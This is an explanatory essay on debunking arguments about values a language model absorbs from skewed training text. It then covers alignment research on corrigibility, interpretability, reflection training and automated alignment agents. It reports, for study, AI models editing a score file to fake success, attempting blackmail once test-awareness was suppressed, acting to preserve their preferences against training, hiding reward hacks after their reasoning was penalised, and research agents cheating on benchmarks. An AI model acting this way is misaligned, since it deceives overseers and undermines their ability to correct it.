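In philosophy, a debunking argument is an attempt to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. Philosophers often cite the example of G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford and accepted a distinction between statements that are true by meaning and those that are true because of facts. He noticed that most people of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and realized that he probably would have too if he had gone there.

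Roger White (2010), in *You Just Believe That Because...*, doubts that a belief's origin alone gives much reason to distrust it. Cohen had some reason to worry, but much of it came from learning that equally able people disagreed with him, which he could have learned without knowing what caused his own view.

One common answer is that an origin undermines a belief only if the process behind it was insensitive to the truth, meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. Let t be the chance that the process produces the belief if it is true, and f the chance that it does so if it is false. Then

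odds that the belief is true, given that the process produced it = odds before × t/f

If t is 90% and f is 30%, even odds become three to one, or a probability of 75%. If both are 90%, the odds don't change, so the fact that someone holds the belief is no evidence for it. An insensitive process can still happen to produce a true belief, so this doesn't show that the belief is false.

Skewed text can still reflect the truth. People over-report green bananas, but if bananas were blue, people would write a lot about blue bananas. A model has better reason to correct for stories about AIs that fight to avoid shutdown, because novelists would write them for the drama whether or not an AI ought to protect itself.

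Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) makes this kind of argument about human values in general. People who cared for their children left more descendants, so natural selection favoured them, and it would have done so whether or not caring for children is good. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have led us to them. Street concludes that there are no such independent truths, but not that people should stop valuing things.

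The model also learned about honesty and kindness from skewed text. If that origin were enough to discredit a value, the model would have to discard these too, even though they are its reason for correcting itself.

Katia Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014) argues that having good grounds for thinking one is mistaken calls for a change of mind, but merely lacking independent grounds for thinking one is reliable does not. Nearly everything lacks such independent grounds, including eyesight, since nobody can check their senses without using them. To show that evolution has probably led people to the wrong values, a debunker has to assume something about which values are right. In terms of the formula, nobody can estimate t and f for a moral belief without some view about which moral beliefs are true.

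A model would therefore need a selective argument, which uses some of its values to criticize another. The advice about parents can be criticized this way. Americans wrote so much of the text because of wealth, early internet access and the dominance of English, and few people anywhere would say that these factors affect what grown children owe their parents. This is a decent reason for the model to be less confident in its advice, but not to start giving the opposite advice.

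### What would a better standard be?

A model that doubts its estimate of deaths from terrorism can look up a mortality table, but there is no comparable reference for what children owe their parents. The closest thing is a survey of what people think they owe, which a model could use to correct its estimate of public opinion, much as it might correct other factual estimates.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of the text comes from a culture where 90% of people put ambition first, and 20% from a culture where 20% do. Then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% of the text favours ambition. If the first culture has only 30% of the world's people and the second has the rest, then 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41% of people favour it. The model would learn that it has been presenting a minority view as common sense.

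But the corrected figure still only measures what people believe. Large majorities have approved of slavery, and a model that adopted the majority view would have approved of it too. To decide whether the 41% or the 59% are right, the model has to use the values it already has. Street makes a similar argument about human reflection. People assess some of their values using others, so if evolution distorted all of them, the values people use to correct the distortion are distorted too.

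One reply is that models have learned moral criticism as well as moral opinions. Training text includes abolitionist pamphlets, memoirs by people who came to reject the way they were raised, and a lot of philosophy. A model can learn from these to ask who is harmed by a custom, or whether its defenders would accept it in someone else's place. When large models got the colour of bananas right, they may have relied on sentences about what most bananas are like, which are less skewed than the rest of the text. A model could use moral criticism in a similar way to correct its values.

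Knowing which sample is less skewed is difficult. With bananas, anyone can check by looking at them. But libraries hold skilful defences of slavery as well as arguments against it, and a model that prefers the abolitionists is again using values it already has. It would probably choose well in this case, partly because the abolitionists won and most later writing sides with them. On a question that people haven't settled, such as how much the suffering of farm animals matters, the same method might only produce better arguments for the prevailing view.

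Developers can also supply a standard from outside the training text. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and character the company wants its models to have and gives its reasons. Its contents don't depend on how many web pages repeat a claim. Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to generally prioritize not undermining human oversight over even its broader ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and could give a model mistaken values that it doesn't detect. Claude may still object or decline to take part. This policy roughly suits a model that might not find a better standard by itself.

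A written standard turns part of a question about values into a question of fact. People who disagree about ethics can often agree on whether a reply was honest as the standard describes honesty. They may still disagree about whether the standard is right, since it reflects the judgement of a fairly small group at one company. A model also interprets words such as "harm" using meanings it learned in pretraining, so some of the skew from that data may return.

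Claude's agreement with the constitution doesn't help much either, because Anthropic trains Claude on it. The constitution itself says that Claude's endorsement is not strong evidence that Anthropic got things right. This debunking argument is sound because successful training would produce the endorsement whether the document was wise or foolish, so t and f are nearly equal.

### Knowing without caring

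Even a model that had found the right standard might not act on it. Rob Bensinger's *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013) responds to the argument that a superintelligent machine would understand what its designers meant and would therefore do it. Bensinger answers that understanding a goal is different from having it. A system could predict its designers' wishes perfectly and treat them as one more fact about its surroundings. The designers have to build in the motive to comply, and they have to get it right before the system is clever enough to explain how.

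People are in a similar position with evolution. Anyone who has studied biology knows that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but hardly anyone considers this a reason to give up contraception.

Language models don't quite fit Bensinger's picture. A model learns a good deal about human values in pretraining, before post-training determines how it behaves, so developers can draw on concepts it already has instead of writing a definition of goodness in code. This probably makes the motive easier to instil, but not automatic. In the experiment with AI shipping clerks, a few contrary examples led a model to break its charter most of the time, even though it still described the charter correctly.

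Anthropic researchers looked for this gap inside models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from July 2026. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, reads a model's internal activations as a list of words that the model is disposed to say at some point, whether or not it ever says them. For each layer it uses the matrix

J = average over many contexts of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

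Multiplying an activation by J estimates its typical effect on the final layer, which the researchers can use to calculate which words the activation makes more likely. Averaging over contexts removes effects specific to one sentence.

In one test from before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, so it went ahead even though a suitable concept was active.

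Another experiment dealt with values directly. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then started its reply with the option it had not preferred. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, much more so than in the base model. Yet in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and it never argued for its own preference. When the reply instead began with a false fact, such as the wrong capital city, or with a choice that clearly didn't suit the person described, Claude defended the mistake only 3% of the time.

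The comparison isn't entirely fair, because going along with a debatable choice is a milder failure than defending a wrong capital. But it suggests that a model's internal objection on a matter of value can have little effect on what it writes.

Knowing about training can also make correction harder. In some experiments, models that reasoned about their training acted to keep their existing preferences.

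Paul Christiano is more hopeful in *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible AI helps people notice and fix its mistakes. Christiano argues that a roughly corrigible AI will tend to become more so, because it will help its overseers find whatever is still wrong with it. He calls the range of starting points from which this happens a broad basin of attraction. If he is right, the designers don't need to get every value right at the start. The model can lack its own theory of what children owe their parents, as long as it tells its developers that its advice on the subject looks skewed and lets them change it.

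How well this works depends on which value is wrong. A skew in family advice doesn't affect the model's disposition to accept correction, but a skew learned from stories about AIs that resist shutdown does, and could put the model outside the basin. Some faults would also go unnoticed by both the model and its overseers, for instance because both learned from much the same text. Christiano argues for the basin but doesn't test it experimentally, so his argument can't establish how wide it is.

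### Training a model on what it would say if asked

The workspace paper also tested a way to connect a written standard to behaviour. Its lens finds words that the model might say later, and the researchers had evidence that the model reasons with these same representations. If so, changing what a model would say when asked to reflect should change how it acts when nobody asks. They call the method counterfactual reflection training, and tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5:

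1. They took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning and had the model start on each, stopping it at a random point. In some cases it had already done something wrong.
2. They added a question, such as what the most honest thing to do now would be.
3. They showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution and had it write a short reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
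4. They removed the principles and fine-tuned the model to produce the reflection without them. The training never rewarded or demonstrated better behaviour in the task itself.

They then ran two tests of honesty that didn't ask the model to reflect. In the first, the model had to write a progress report on the work of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one in the code. In the second, the model played a professional with hidden instructions to mislead people, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks so that clients would pay more. Another language model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). Training had made certain ethical concepts more active, and the researchers also repeated the tests with those concepts removed from the model's activations.

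| | Fabricated bug | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, concepts removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, concepts removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Removing the concepts undid nearly all of the improvement on the fabricated bug, so training seems to have worked by making the model use ideas such as honesty while it read the task. The evidence from the hidden instructions is weaker, because removing the concepts made the trained model worse by 0.18 but also made the untrained model worse by 0.10, so part of the damage was unrelated to the training.

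The model wrote the reflections itself after seeing the principles, so it must already have been able to apply them, but it didn't tend to do so unprompted. The experiment partly answers Bensinger, because training turned knowledge of a standard into some motive to follow it. However, people picked the principles and the questions, and both tests concern honesty, a value that Anthropic had already trained into the model and that almost nobody disputes.

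A model may also behave better in a test than it would elsewhere. In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but it did so in 13 when the researchers removed concepts related to being tested. It still declined in the great majority of runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour depended only partly on recognising the test.

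### When correction teaches a model to keep quiet

Training on what a model writes about its own conduct can also backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

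A rough calculation shows how misleading this could be. If there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 open, and the total rose in line with the signs, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Someone counting only open hacks would see a 10% fall, and someone counting suspicious words would see a 61% fall, even though the total had risen by 26% and the number of silent hacks had roughly quadrupled.

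Reflection training and the accidental penalty both acted on text in which a model discusses what it is doing, but they had opposite effects on honesty, probably because the penalty discouraged mentioning the hack while the reflections were examples of admitting to it. Reflection training also didn't act on the model's reasoning during the task. Two experiments on different models can't establish this explanation, but the Google case gives a good reason not to penalise a model for what it reveals about its values, because developers need that information to find the remaining faults.

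### Leaving the repair to AI researchers

If a model can't correct itself, another model might be able to. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this with agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a small open model of two to seven billion parameters, and used the score to plan its next attempt. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use data from the benchmarks. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general ability.

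For each benchmark, they measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined three to five benchmarks per problem with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. A method that closed 90%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 42%, compared with an ordinary average of 60%. The table shows the best method for each problem.

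| Problem | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Violating privacy | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

For all ten problems, the top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Results didn't carry over when the agents targeted a single benchmark, so the agents needed several independent measures of the same fault.

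The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers worked on. Chen and colleagues point out that this isn't a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figures are also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores usually reflects some luck. The team excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 runs for cheating, for example because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score or had secretly used benchmark data.

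This is the best evidence that outside correction can fix bad dispositions with few resources, whatever text they came from. But people had already decided what counted as deception or social bias and built tests for them, so the agents never had to judge whether a value was wrong. For the model that gives American advice about parents, writing the benchmark would be most of the problem, because someone would have to decide what good advice looks like.

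Models are much worse at judgements that no benchmark can settle. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers tended to agree. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. With so few pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 60% about one time in 25.

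The test may underrate both the people and the models. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong estimated that the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models got little room to think and no web search. The test also scores agreement with researchers, who could share the same mistakes, so a model with better judgement would lose points for correctly disagreeing with them.

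Having AI systems check one another's work would help less than it seems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI was trying to deceive them. One reason it gives is that research agents share weights, training methods and data, so their errors are likely to be correlated. Suppose each of ten reviewers has an even chance of missing a flaw. All ten will miss it about once in a thousand times if they err independently, but half the time if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot.

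Human oversight of such research also has practical limits. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened, and the agents often raised the score without achieving the purpose of the task.
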